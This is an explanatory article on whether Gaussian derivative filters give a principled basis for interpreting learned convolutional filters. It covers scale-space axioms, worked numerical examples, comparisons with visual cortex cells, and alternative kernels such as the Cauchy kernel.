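# Gaussian Derivative Filters as a Basis for Interpreting Learned Convolutional Features

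## Convolutional filters and what it would mean to interpret them

A Gaussian derivative filter is a small array of numbers that measures how the brightness of an image changes around a point, after slight blurring. Its shape comes from differentiating the Gaussian, the bell curve of statistics. Engineers use these filters to find edges, lines and blobs. Theorists have derived them from a few assumptions about how a visual system should treat position and size, in work known as scale-space theory. Convolutional neural networks instead learn their filters, as training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on example images. Many of the learned filters still look like Gaussian derivatives. Possible explanations include scale-space theory, the statistics of natural images, the dynamics of training and the architecture of the networks. It is a separate question whether knowing a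 filter's shape helps anyone understand what the network does with it.

### Convolution, channels and layers

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers. A colour image is three grids, called channels, for red, green and blue. A filter, or kernel, is a much smaller grid of weights. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes convolution as sliding the filter across the image. At each position, the computer multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with large values wherever the patch under the filter resembles the pattern of weights. The weights stay the same at every position, so a filter that picks out vertical edges can do so anywhere in the image.

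When the input has several channels, the filter has a separate small grid for each, and the layer adds the results into a single feature map. A layer with 96 filters therefore turns a three-channel photograph into 96 feature maps. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, and the 96 maps become the input channels of the next layer. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one larger convolution. Training starts from random weights and changes them using backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error.

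An ordinary convolutional filter combines neighbouring pixels and mixes channels in the same step. A depthwise-separable layer does this in two steps, which Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues write as two formulas in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025). The depthwise step convolves each channel X_c with its own filter K_c, giving Y_c = X_c ∗ K_c. The pointwise step then forms weighted sums of the filtered channels at each pixel, Z = Σ Y_c W_c, without using neighbouring pixels.

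The split greatly reduces the number of weights. With C input channels, C output channels and k×k filters, an ordinary layer needs k²C² weights, while a depthwise-separable layer needs k²C + C². For 7×7 filters and 96 channels, that is 451,584 weights compared with 13,920. According to *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (2026), the split also considerably reduces computation, provided that the hardware and software can exploit it.

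The split also makes filters easier to inspect. Deep inside an ordinary network, one filter is a stack of perhaps hundreds of small grids whose outputs the layer adds together, so it is hard to judge one grid without the rest. A depthwise layer has one grid per channel. ConvNeXt, an architecture from 2022, consists mainly of blocks with 7×7 depthwise filters. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, point out that these filters are the only part of a block that combines information from different places in the image, so inspecting them covers all of the block's spatial filtering.

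### Gaussian derivatives and Gabor functions

The two-dimensional Gaussian kernel is

g(x, y; σ) = (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²)

where x and y are distances from the centre and σ, the scale, is the standard deviation in pixels. Convolving an image with it replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings. The result is a blurred image, and σ sets how far the blur reaches. Some authors measure the same quantity as a variance, s = σ².

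Differentiating the kernel once along x gives

g_x = −(x / σ²) · g

which has a positive lobe on one side and a negative lobe on the other. It responds where brightness changes from left to right, as it does across a vertical edge. Differentiating again gives

g_xx = ((x² − σ²) / σ⁴) · g

which has a negative strip 2σ wide between two positive flanks. This filter responds to bars and lines: positively to a dark bar on a bright ground, negatively to a bright bar on a dark one. Uniform brightness and a steady ramp both leave it at zero. The sum of g_xx and the corresponding vertical filter g_yy, known as the Laplacian of the Gaussian, responds to round spots.

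Convolving with g_x gives the same result as blurring the image and then differentiating it. The textbook chapter *Image Derivatives* gives two reasons for blurring first. First, subtracting one noisy pixel from its neighbour doubles the variance of the noise, while the real difference between neighbours is usually small, so noise dominates the derivative of an unblurred image. Second, the ordinary derivative does not exist at a perfectly sharp edge, but the convolution with g_x always exists.

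A row of ten pixels can show how the filter works. The first five have brightness 10 and the last five have brightness 50. A small approximation to the first Gaussian derivative has the five weights −1, −2, 0, 2 and 1, each divided by 8. Applying it is equivalent to blurring with weights ¼, ½, ¼, then subtracting each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour and halving the result. When the filter is centred on the third pixel, it covers only pixels of brightness 10, so its positive and negative weights cancel and the output is 0. When it is centred on the fourth, the output is (−10 − 20 + 0 + 20 + 50) / 8 = 5.

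| Pixel at the filter's centre | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of that pixel | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Filter response | 0 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The response is zero on the flat stretches, however bright they are. The edge gives a positive bump, which would be negative if the bright side were on the left. On a ramp that rises by 1 per pixel, the response is exactly 1 everywhere. Lindeberg and colleagues use this property to make learned edge filters comparable, rescaling each one according to its response to a ramp. In the continuous version, a step of height 1 gives a response shaped like a one-dimensional Gaussian, with a peak of about 0.40/σ at the edge.

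Strict convolution flips the filter before sliding it, so g_x responds positively to an edge that brightens towards the right even though its formula has the positive lobe on the left. The worked example slides the weights without flipping them, as is common in deep learning. Dumoulin and Visin note that the two conventions are interchangeable when the network learns the kernel, since training can arrive at the mirrored weights.

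The textbook chapter *Filter Banks* shows that cos θ · g_x + sin θ · g_y is the first derivative along the direction θ, so weighted sums of just these two filters can detect edges at any angle. Second derivatives in any direction are weighted sums of three filters.

The main rival description of learned filters is the Gabor function, a sinusoid multiplied by a Gaussian envelope. Alekseev and Bobe (2019), in *GaborNet*, use the real-valued form

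exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(ωx′ + ψ)

where x′ and y′ are the coordinates after rotation by an angle θ, ω sets the spacing of the stripes and ψ shifts them under the envelope. With ψ = 0 a bright stripe sits in the middle and the filter responds to bars. With ψ at a quarter of a cycle it has opposite lobes on either side of the centre and responds to edges. With many stripes under the envelope, it responds to stripes of matching width and direction, such as those in the chapter's photograph of a zebra.

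A Gabor function can have any number of stripes, whereas the order of a Gaussian derivative fixes its number of lobes. The weights of the centred bar version of the Gabor function do not sum to zero, so a narrow one responds to uniform brightness, which is a small flaw in a detector. The two families overlap when ω is small compared with 1/σ. In that case sin(ωx) is close to ωx across the whole envelope, and the edge-type Gabor function has nearly the same shape as a first Gaussian derivative.

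### AlexNet's first layer

The discussion about learned filters started with the first layer of AlexNet, a network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They trained it on 1.3 million photographs to distinguish 1,000 classes. Newer networks overtook it long ago as a classifier, but pictures of its first layer still circulate. That layer has 96 filters, each with 11×11 pixels and three colour channels, or 363 weights, and each filter can be shown as a tiny colour image. Most of these images are easy to name. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) lists blobs and oriented edges and bars of various sizes. The network learned these patterns even though the training procedure did not specify any of them.

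Other networks show the same pattern. *Convergent Learning* (2015), which compared separately trained networks, describes first layers as tending towards oriented edge filters and blobs of colour when the training images are natural ones. The networks it compared still differed in the details. In one network, the two most active filters responded to constant areas of black or light blue, but none of the eight most active filters in two other networks did anything similar.

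Other ways of training can break this pattern. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), an AlexNet trained on raw colour images without human labels learned first-layer filters that mostly captured colour alone. Edge detectors appeared when the researchers first passed the images through a Sobel filter, itself a simple derivative filter. So the AlexNet architecture does not guarantee edge and bar filters. The formulas above also only partly fit the colour blobs, because they describe a single channel. A Gaussian can match a blob's round outline, but it does not explain why the weights are, say, positive in the red channel and negative in the green.

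### Covariance and invariance

Much of the theoretical case for Gaussian derivatives rests on how their responses change when an image is resized. For example, a photograph might show a dark lamp post, 8 pixels wide, against a bright sky. The bar filter g_xx with σ = 4 has a central strip of the same width. If post and sky differ in brightness by 1, the filter's response at the middle of the post is 0.48, after multiplying by σ² to make responses at different scales comparable. When the photograph is enlarged to twice its size, the post becomes 16 pixels wide, the filter's central strip covers only half that width, and the response drops to 0.22. A filter with σ = 8, placed at the corresponding point, gives 0.48 again.

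The response has moved to another scale without changing its value. This property is called scale covariance, or scale equivariance in machine learning papers. Lindeberg (2026), in *An axiomatic theory of spatial and spatio-temporal receptive fields*, states the rule for blurred images as L′ = L, provided that the variance s grows by a factor of S² when the image grows by a factor of S. In the lamp-post example, S is 2 and s rises from 16 to 64. Covariance is a property of a whole family of filters, so a network with only the σ = 4 filter lacks the σ = 8 filter it needs to match the enlarged post.

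Scale invariance is a property of the final output. A classifier that answers "lamp post" for both photographs is invariant to that enlargement, even if its internal responses differ. Covariant responses can be made invariant by taking the largest one over all scales, which gives 0.48 for both photographs but loses the information about the post's size. Position can be treated similarly. Convolution makes responses shift with the image, and pooling then keeps only the largest or average value in each small window, which gives what Dumoulin and Visin describe as invariance to small translations.

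### Four claims about a principled basis

Calling Gaussian derivatives a principled basis for interpreting learned filters can mean any of four things: that the derivatives describe the filters compactly, that they can replace the filters, that the theory behind them explains the filters, or that a filter's shape shows what a feature means. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

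A description of a 7×7 filter is compact if a few numbers, such as an order of differentiation, a direction, a scale and a strength, can approximate its 49 weights with little error. The limit to a few numbers matters because a sum of enough Gaussian derivatives of different orders can reproduce any 7×7 filter exactly, even random noise. A convincing test would report the error over all the filters in a layer and compare it with the error of other families that have the same number of adjustable parameters. Measuring only the best-fitting filters would understate the layer's error. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) fitted Gabor functions to first-layer filters and kept for further analysis the 48 filters that correlated best with their fits. That was reasonable for a study of how orientations are arranged, but those 48 filters don't show how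 well Gabor functions describe the layer as a whole.

To show functional replacement, an experimenter replaces learned filters with idealised ones and measures the network's accuracy. Alekseev and Bobe constrained the first layer of AlexNet to Gabor functions with adjustable parameters and trained the whole network on ImageNet. It classified 56.0 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 56.7 per cent for the ordinary version. Lindeberg and colleagues later used eight idealised filters throughout a ConvNeXt network in a similar experiment.

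Such results show that the idealised filters suffice, but not that the learned filters had that form, since the rest of the network trains around whatever filters it gets and may work well with many different ones. Babaiee and colleagues took depthwise filters from a ConvNeXt trained on man-made objects, froze them in a new network and trained its other weights on natural objects. Accuracy was 86.9 per cent, the same as for a network that had learned its own filters, and it was still 86.2 per cent when they shuffled the filters at random across the layers. Because accuracy can change so little, a replacement experiment needs controls that could fail, such as random filters or another family of filters of equal size.

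Explaining a filter means identifying what caused its shape. Lindeberg offers such an explanation for biological vision, deriving the shapes of receptive fields (the weighting patterns through which cells take in the image) from symmetry requirements. These requirements specify how a visual system ought to behave, but training a network only reduces its classification error. Extending the argument to artificial networks therefore requires showing that reducing the error pushes filters towards the derived shapes. The derivations also cover only the first layer of a visual system. Lindeberg and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable argument had shown Gaussian derivatives to be necessary in the higher layers, where similar shapes also appear.

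Resemblance to Gaussian derivatives alone cannot show which explanation is correct, because the rival explanations also predict edge-like and blob-like filters. Useful experiments vary one possible cause and hold the others fixed, for example by training the same architecture on images with altered statistics, or by keeping the images the same and changing the training objective.

The most ambitious claim is that we can tell what a feature means from its filter's shape. This is nearly true in the first layer, where the input is the photograph itself and a first derivative of brightness is an edge signal. In a deeper layer, the same filter takes the derivative of a feature map. If that map is high on fur, the filter marks where fur begins, but nothing about fur can be read from its 49 weights. Evidence for meaning therefore has to come from outside the filter. One common method is to collect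 the images that activate a unit most strongly. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* does this and finds that some units in the last convolutional layer respond to kinds of object and others to styles such as drawing. A stricter test would be to predict from the filter's shape alone which images will activate a unit, then check the prediction on images that weren't used to form it.

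## The case for symmetry: deriving Gaussian derivatives from axioms

Scale-space theory explains Gaussian derivatives without using training images. Its proponents state what the first stage of any general-purpose visual system should do, then prove that only one family of blurring filters can do it. Tony Lindeberg, who has taken this approach furthest, likens it in *Normative theory of visual receptive fields* (2017) to theoretical physics, where symmetries narrow down the possible laws of nature. In vision, the symmetries concern changes that leave an object the same, whether it moves across the field of view, its surface tilts, or the observer steps back. A good first stage should respond to each of these changes in an orderly way.

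If that is right, cells in a cat's brain resemble filters in a trained network because both have to cope with the same changes. The theory may describe the filters an ideal learner would arrive at, so Lindeberg does not present it as a competitor to accounts based on learning.

Iijima published a derivation of the Gaussian from axioms in Japanese in 1962, long before today's networks. Andrew Witkin coined the term "scale-space" in 1983, having observed that Gaussian blurring of a one-dimensional signal never creates new peaks or troughs. In 1984 Jan Koenderink gave the first proof in the Western literature that the blurring has to be Gaussian. He assumed that blurring treats all positions and scales alike and never creates new surfaces of equal brightness as the scale increases. *Generalized Gaussian scale-space axiomatics* (Lindeberg, 2010) reviews these proofs and gives a more general one,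 which appeared in shorter form in a journal in 2011. The more general proof requires linearity, translation covariance, the semi-group property and non-enhancement of local extrema, along with some technical smoothness conditions.

### From four requirements to the Gaussian

Let f be an image and L(x; s) the brightness at point x after blurring by an amount s. Linearity means that the response to the sum of two images is the sum of their responses, and doubling the contrast doubles the response. Lindeberg requires linearity because many later processes share the output of the first stage, so that stage should make as few irreversible decisions as possible. The requirement covers only the step that combines neighbouring pixels, so a visual system may still transform each pixel's brightness beforehand or apply nonlinear operations afterwards.

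Translation covariance means that shifting the image shifts the response by the same distance. Without it, the interpretation of an object could depend on where it lies in the image.

These two requirements already force the operation to be a convolution. Any image is a sum of points of light of different strengths. By linearity, the response to the image is the sum of the responses to the points. By translation covariance, each point produces the same pattern T, centred on the point's own position. Adding up the shifted and weighted copies of T gives

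L(x; s) = ∫ T(x − u; s) f(u) du

which is the definition of convolution. A convolutional layer has this structure before training begins, apart from effects at the image border and of skipping pixels, so this part of the argument carries over to networks directly. The rest of the argument concerns the shape of T, and training leaves a network free to choose that shape.

The semi-group property restricts the kernel's shape by requiring that blurring by s₁ and then by s₂ equal a single blur by s₁ + s₂ with a kernel from the same family. Gaussians have this property when s is the variance. For example, blurring with σ = 3 and then with σ = 4 is the same as blurring once with σ = 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. Square averaging windows do not have it, because averaging twice over a square gives a kernel that peaks in the middle. The property is motivated by consistency between scales. If every step from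 a finer to a coarser image has the same form, anything that holds for the step from the original image to a blurred one also holds for the step from one blurred image to a coarser one.

The Fourier transform shows how much this requirement settles. It describes an image as a sum of sinusoidal stripe patterns, each with a frequency ω that gives the direction and fineness of its stripes. A convolution multiplies each pattern by a factor T̂(ω; s), so the semi-group property becomes

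T̂(ω; s₁) · T̂(ω; s₂) = T̂(ω; s₁ + s₂)

If the factor varies continuously with s and equals 1 when there is no blur, the only solutions are exponentials:

T̂(ω; s) = exp(s · a(ω))

For example, if a blur of s = 1 leaves 80 per cent of a pattern's contrast, s = 2 must leave 64 per cent and s = 3 about 51 per cent. The semi-group property does not determine a(ω), the rate at which each pattern fades.

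The differential equation ∂L/∂s = AL expresses the same result. The operator A turns the current image into its rate of change under further blurring. In the Fourier domain, A multiplies each pattern by a(ω). *Non-enhancement of local extrema and infinitesimal generator*, a KTH web page, notes that functional analysis guarantees that A exists if the blur depends continuously enough on s. Lindeberg's proof requires a somewhat stronger continuity condition, which ensures that the rate of change exists at every point of a smooth image.

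The fourth requirement determines A almost completely. Blurring should simplify an image, so anything visible at a coarse scale should come from something at a finer one. Averaging windows can break this rule. For example, a window 2 pixels wide erases stripes that repeat every 2 pixels, because it always covers one full cycle. A window 3 pixels wide brings the stripes back with about a fifth of their original contrast and with bright and dark swapped, so the coarser scale shows structure that was absent at the finer one.

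In one dimension, theorists can exclude such effects by requiring that blurring never create a new peak or trough. No useful linear blur satisfies this condition in two dimensions. For instance, two hills joined by a narrow, sloping ridge may have a single peak until blurring wears down the ridge and leaves the lower hill as a second peak. Lindeberg therefore uses a different condition, non-enhancement of local extrema, which requires that as s increases, the brightness at a local maximum does not rise and the brightness at a local minimum does not fall.

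The proof uses counterexamples to rule out most of the terms that A might contain. Suppose the rate of change at a point depended on brightness some distance away. Take an image with a maximum at that point and add a separate patch at that distance. The point is still a maximum, but a patch of the right sign and sufficient strength would make the brightness there rise with s. A can therefore depend only on the brightness and its derivatives at the point itself.

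A cannot use derivatives above the second order either. The bowl-shaped image x² + y² has a minimum at its centre, and adding a term βx³ leaves that minimum in place for any β. The third derivative of the added term is 6β, which can take any value, so an operator that used third derivatives could deepen the minimum. A also cannot use the brightness itself, because adding a constant to the image would then change the rate without affecting which points are minima. First derivatives are zero at every smooth maximum and minimum, so the condition does not restrict them. Second derivatives are allowed if their coefficients are not negative in any direction. Otherwise, a bowl steep enough in a direction with a negative coefficient would deepen.

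This leaves the equation

∂L/∂s = ½ ∇ᵀ(Σ₀∇L) − δ₀ᵀ∇L

where ∇L is the vector of first derivatives, the matrix Σ₀ sets how fast the image blurs in each direction and the vector δ₀ makes it drift sideways. Requiring the kernel to be mirror-symmetric removes the drift. If the blur also treats all directions alike, the equation becomes

∂L/∂s = ½ (∂²L/∂x² + ∂²L/∂y²)

This is the diffusion equation, which also describes heat spreading through a metal plate. At a hot spot neither second derivative is positive, so the spot cannot get hotter. Likewise, a cold spot cannot get colder. The solutions therefore satisfy the fourth requirement.

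Differentiating a stripe pattern twice multiplies it by minus the square of its frequency. The unknown rate is therefore a(ω) = −|ω|²/2, so the contrast factor is exp(−s|ω|²/2), the Fourier transform of a Gaussian with variance s. With a general matrix Σ₀, the same steps give a Gaussian with elliptical contours.

In this derivation, scale covariance follows from the four requirements, although none of them refers to objects seen from different distances. Stretching an image by a factor S divides its second derivatives by S², so the stretched image obeys the same equation if s increases by a factor of S². Other derivations assume scale covariance from the start. The 2017 paper, for example, requires covariance under resizing and tilting. Luc Florack's derivation, outlined on the KTH page *Scale invariance*, combines scale invariance with rotational symmetry and the semi-group property. These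 three conditions allow a family of kernels, so Florack added another condition to reach the Gaussian.

The choice of axioms affects what we can conclude from a failed test. Suppose a visual system has filters at all the necessary scales but treats enlarged images inconsistently. Under Lindeberg's 2010 derivation, the system must violate at least one of the simpler requirements. If a derivation instead assumes covariance, we learn only that the system lacks a property the theorist wanted it to have.

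### Derivatives and the size of a blob

The requirements determine how to blur an image, but they do not imply that a visual system should differentiate it. Lindeberg adds derivatives separately, following Koenderink and Andrea van Doorn, who argued in 1992 that derivatives are the natural operators to apply to a blurred image. One reason is that the derivatives of L satisfy the same diffusion equation as L. Further blurring therefore cannot strengthen an isolated peak in an edge response, and a system can compute coarse edge responses by blurring fine ones. The brightness and its first few derivatives at a point are also enough to approximate the surrounding pattern, as in a Taylor series.

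Derivative filters can also give the same response under different lighting. If a visual system first takes the logarithm of brightness, doubling the illumination adds the same constant, log 2, everywhere. Every derivative removes that constant, so the response doesn't change. This is exact only if the illumination changes by the same factor across the whole area the filter covers.

Blurring flattens an image, so derivatives tend to shrink as σ grows. To make them comparable across scales, a scale-normalised derivative of order m includes a factor of σ to the power m. Lindeberg states that this makes the size of the response covariant under resizing, and the proof is short.

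Let f′ be the image f enlarged by a factor S, so that f′(Sx) = f(x). Blur the original by s and the enlargement by S²s. Then

L′(Sx; S²s) = ∫ f′(Su) g(S(x − u); S²s) S² du = ∫ f(u) g(x − u; s) du = L(x; s)

The factor S² comes from the larger area of integration. It cancels because a Gaussian that is S times as wide is S² times lower. The blurred images therefore agree at corresponding points. Each differentiation in the enlarged image divides the result by S, since the same change in brightness takes place over S times the distance, so

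∂ᵐL′ = S⁻ᵐ ∂ᵐL

The enlarged image's scale is σ′ = Sσ, which gives

(σ′)ᵐ ∂ᵐL′ = Sᵐσᵐ · S⁻ᵐ ∂ᵐL = σᵐ ∂ᵐL

The normalised responses are equal, as with the lamp post that gave 0.48 in both photographs.

A round blob shows what a system can do with this property. Let the blob's brightness be exp(−(x² + y²) / 2s₀), which has a height of 1 and a width of σ₀ = √s₀. This is 2πs₀ times a Gaussian kernel with variance s₀. By the semi-group property, blurring it by s gives 2πs₀ times a Gaussian kernel with variance s + s₀. The Laplacian of a Gaussian kernel with variance v equals −1/(πv²) at the centre. Substituting v = s + s₀ and multiplying by s, the normalising factor for a second-order derivative, gives a response at the blob's centre with magnitude

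2 · s · s₀ / (s + s₀)²

The response is negative for a bright blob and positive for a dark one. Its magnitude depends only on the ratio s/s₀ and peaks at 1/2 when s = s₀, for blobs of any size.

| Filter scale σ, in pixels | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a blob with σ₀ = 4 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Response to a blob with σ₀ = 8 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

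Doubling the blob's size moves the row of responses one column to the right. A system with filters at several scales can therefore determine the blob's size from the filter that responds most strongly. Without normalisation the magnitude would be 2s₀ / (s + s₀)², which is greatest for the smallest filter whatever the blob's size.

### Tilted surfaces and elongated filters

Rescaling a circular Gaussian can compensate for a change of distance but not for a change of viewing angle. Suppose a poster with a round spot faces the viewer, then turns 60 degrees about its vertical axis. The spot's image changes from a circle to an ellipse half as wide as it is high. A circular filter that matched the original image would now also cover some of the surrounding poster, and no circular filter of another size would match the ellipse exactly.

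The general solution of the diffusion equation already includes the filter needed here. It is the affine Gaussian kernel

g(x; Σ) = (1 / (2π √det Σ)) · exp(−xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x / 2)

where the 2×2 covariance matrix Σ sets the size, elongation and orientation of the elliptical contours. If a change of view moves each image point x to Ax, where A is a 2×2 matrix, the blurred images match when Σ′ = AΣAᵀ. For the turned poster, A halves horizontal distances and leaves vertical ones alone. A circular filter with σ = 4 therefore corresponds to one with σ = 2 horizontally and σ = 4 vertically.

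Under real perspective, the nearer side of a poster shrinks less than the farther side, so a single matrix A is accurate only for a small patch of a smooth surface. Lindeberg calls for finer scales where the geometry changes quickly within a filter's area, and excludes edges where one object hides another. Many of the edges that help people recognise objects are outlines of this kind. The filters can still respond to them, but the argument about matching two views of one surface does not cover them.

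Differentiating an affine Gaussian across its long axis gives an elongated edge or bar filter. Lindeberg writes the general filter as σ_φᵐ ∂_φᵐ g(x; Σ), where φ is the direction of differentiation, m the order and σ_φ the amount of smoothing in that direction. The elongation κ is the smoothing perpendicular to φ divided by the smoothing along it. A fully covariant family also needs filters that differentiate along directions other than the ellipse's axes, because tilting a surface can move the two out of alignment. This gives four spatial parameters: size, orientation, elongation and skew. The corresponding theory for video adds three more: preferred direction of motion, speed and duration. For live vision, the smoothing over time uses only past images.

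Elongation also makes a filter more selective for orientation, as Lindeberg shows in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor* (2025). If the spacing of the stripes is chosen at each angle to give the strongest response, a first-derivative filter's response drops to half its maximum when the stripes turn by an angle whose tangent is √3/κ. That angle is 60 degrees for a circular Gaussian (κ = 1), 41 degrees for κ = 2 and 19 degrees for κ = 5. Researchers who accept the model can use this relation to estimate elongation from measurements of selectivity.

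### Comparison with cells in the visual system

The cortical cells closest to the theory are the simple cells of the mammalian primary visual cortex (V1), which receives signals from the retina through the lateral geniculate nucleus. Like derivative filters, these cells have separate areas where light excites or inhibits them, add up their input roughly linearly, and give no net response to uniform light.

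The 2017 paper compares idealised filters with published recordings, mainly from work by DeAngelis and colleagues. Its spatial examples include these:

| Recorded cell | Idealised filter | σ, in degrees of visual angle |
|---|---|---|
| Geniculate cell with a round centre and surround | Laplacian of the Gaussian | 0.6 in every direction |
| V1 simple cell responding to brightness | First derivative of an affine Gaussian | 0.45 across the edge, 1.4 along it |
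| V1 simple cell responding to red against green | First derivative, applied to red minus green | 0.2 across the edge, 0.6 along it |

Both simple cells are about three times as long as they are wide, so a circular Gaussian would describe them badly. The paper also reports Richard Young's finding that Gaussian derivatives up to the fourth order worked well as models of receptive fields in cats and monkeys.

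Lindeberg accurately calls the agreement qualitative. The comparisons show a measured receptive field beside an idealised one with suitable parameters, and the lobes visibly match in number and arrangement, but there is no average error over a large, unselected sample of cells. In *Do the receptive fields in the primary visual cortex span a variability* (2025), Lindeberg acknowledges that few complete recordings are publicly available and that more evidence is needed to support or reject the hypothesis of affine covariance.

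The theory predicts that, to match views from different distances and angles, the cortex needs a population of cells whose receptive fields vary along every parameter of the model. Lindeberg (2025), in *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex*, reviews the evidence for each parameter. The evidence is clearest for orientation. Maps of the cortex in cats and other higher mammals show cells for all orientations in an orderly layout, though these maps would fit almost any theory of edge detection.

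Size is harder to test because the semi-group property allows a brain to represent only the finest scale in V1 and compute coarser ones later by further blurring. Lindeberg accepts either this arrangement or one with several scales in V1, so little variation in size among simple cells would not count against the theory.

Elongation is a better test, because variation in elongation follows from the argument about tilted surfaces and is not needed to detect edges. Until recently the evidence was indirect. Nauhaus and colleagues found in 2008 that cells near the centres of the pinwheel patterns in the orientation map respond to a broad range of orientations, while cells farther out are more selective. If selectivity reflects elongation, elongation must vary too. But this inference assumes the Gaussian derivative model, and selectivity may differ between cells for other reasons, such as differences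 in firing threshold. Lindeberg wrote in *Relationships between the degrees of freedom in the affine Gaussian derivative model* (2025) that there appeared to be no direct measurements from enough cells to settle the question.

More direct evidence came in 2026, when Meshcherina, Auffarth and Lindeberg reconstructed the receptive fields of simple cells in mouse V1. They used Allen Institute recordings made with calcium imaging, which makes active cells light up under a microscope. According to Lindeberg, the degree of elongation varied by a factor of 5. This quantifies variation that researchers had previously inferred from the model.

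The result agrees with the theory, but this is weak support because the theory predicts only that elongation should vary, not by how much or how many cells should have each value. Accounts based on learning can also accommodate varied cells. One illustration in the 2017 paper allows a sharper prediction. It uses filters that correspond to surfaces facing evenly in all directions over a hemisphere. If receptive fields followed that distribution, half of them would be more than twice as long as wide, and a fifth would be more than five times as long. A range of elongations alone cannot decide whether the theory is right, but comparing these proportions with the measured distribution would be a test it could fail.

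Mice are also an awkward species for testing the Gaussian derivative model. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues probed small parts of receptive fields with patches of moving stripes and found that orientation preference could differ within a single field. In the classical model for primates, one orientation applies throughout. A 2026 announcement from the University of Göttingen describes mouse neurons with two-part receptive fields that respond to differences in texture or fineness of detail between regions, which a single linear derivative of brightness cannot do.

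Lindeberg accepts part of this objection in *Direction and speed selectivity properties for spatio-temporal receptive fields* (2025), noting that the work of Fu and colleagues suggests that receptive fields in mice are more complex than the Gaussian derivative model and that complex features emerge earlier in the visual pathway in mice than in primates. The elongation measurements therefore come from mice, where the model describes only some of the cells. The better qualitative matches come from cats and monkeys, but no comparable direct survey of elongation was available for those species in 2025.

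## Which axioms single out the Gaussian, and what they leave free

Two of the four requirements in Lindeberg's proof, linearity and translation covariance, hold for every convolutional layer, so they cannot explain why learned filters have the shapes they do. The explanation would have to come from the semi-group property, non-enhancement of local extrema, or scale covariance, which some derivations assume from the start. Dropping these requirements one at a time shows what each contributes.

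### Scale covariance allows any shape

Scale covariance has the most obvious connection to vision, but on its own it does not restrict a filter's shape at all. Take any pattern h and make a filter for every scale by stretching it:

T(x; σ) = σ⁻² h(x/σ)

This family is scale-covariant for any h. The proof is the same change of variables used for the Gaussian, and it does not depend on the Gaussian's formula. Scale-normalised Gaussian derivatives have this form, as would a family of filters shaped like the letter R.

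Gabor functions are also scale covariant if their stripes widen in proportion to the envelope, which makes them a family of Gabor wavelets. If a filter with σ = 4 and stripes repeating every 8 pixels suits a photograph, one with σ = 8 and stripes repeating every 16 pixels suits the same photograph at twice the size. Finding one shape at several sizes in a trained network would therefore be evidence of scale covariance, but would not favour Gaussian derivatives over Gabor functions.

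*Deep Scale-spaces* (Worrall and Welling, 2019) describes a network that uses Gaussian blurring but lets the learned filters take any shape. The network blurs the image by increasing amounts to get a stack of coarser copies, then applies the same learned filter to every copy, spacing the filter's weights more widely on the coarser ones. When the image shrinks by a factor of two, the responses move to another level of the stack, apart from errors where the stack ends. This holds for any weights that training produces.

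### Dropping non-enhancement

Suppose we keep the semi-group property and scale covariance, require the blur to treat all directions alike, and drop non-enhancement. The semi-group property again gives a contrast factor of exp(s · a(ω)). Treating all directions alike makes a depend only on |ω|. Scale covariance then requires that stretching the image have the same effect as changing s, which is possible only if a is a power of |ω|. This leaves

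T̂(ω; s) = exp(−s|ω|^α)

Pauwels, Van Gool and colleagues (1995), in *An extended class of scale-invariant and recursive scale space filters*, derived this one-parameter family. The kernels are non-negative, and so compute true weighted averages, only for α between 0 and 2. The Gaussian is the case α = 2. At α = 1 the kernel in one dimension is the Cauchy kernel,

T(x; s) = s / (π(s² + x²))

and its two-dimensional counterpart is the Poisson kernel. Cauchy widths add directly, so blurring by 3 and then by 4 equals blurring by 7, not by 5 as with Gaussians.

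Papers define α differently. *The Poisson Scale-Space* (Felsberg and Sommer, 2002) uses it for the power of the frequency, as above. Others use it for the power of the Laplacian, which already contains the square of the frequency, so in their notation the Poisson kernel has α = ½ and the Gaussian has α = 1.

Felsberg and Sommer checked that the Poisson kernel satisfies linearity, translation covariance, the semi-group property, scale and rotation covariance and positivity. This contradicted a uniqueness proof by Iijima, which they found had implicitly assumed that the contrast factor is smooth at frequency zero, where exp(−s|ω|) has a corner. They also motivated the kernel physically, as a description of how an idealised, infinitely large lens spreads the light of a point when the image is out of focus. Duits, Florack and colleagues (2004) also called Poisson blurring a viable alternative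 to Gaussian blurring in *On the Axioms of Scale Space Theory*.

The Cauchy kernel fails non-enhancement because its tails are heavy. Take a one-dimensional image with a small peak of brightness 1/(1 + x²) and, 100 pixels to the right, a very large peak of the same width but 20,000 times the height. Cauchy blurring by s changes the brightness at the small peak to

1/(1 + s) + 20,000(1 + s) / ((1 + s)² + 100²)

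The small peak loses its own light, but light from the large peak replaces it faster:

| Cauchy blur s | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light from the small peak | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Light from the large peak | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Total brightness | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.50 |

At s = 1, the local maximum has moved about a third of a pixel to the right and is brighter than before. Gaussian blurring with σ = 1 lowers the same maximum from 3.00 to 2.66. Under Cauchy blurring, the rate of change at a point depends on distant brightness, which Lindeberg's proof excludes.

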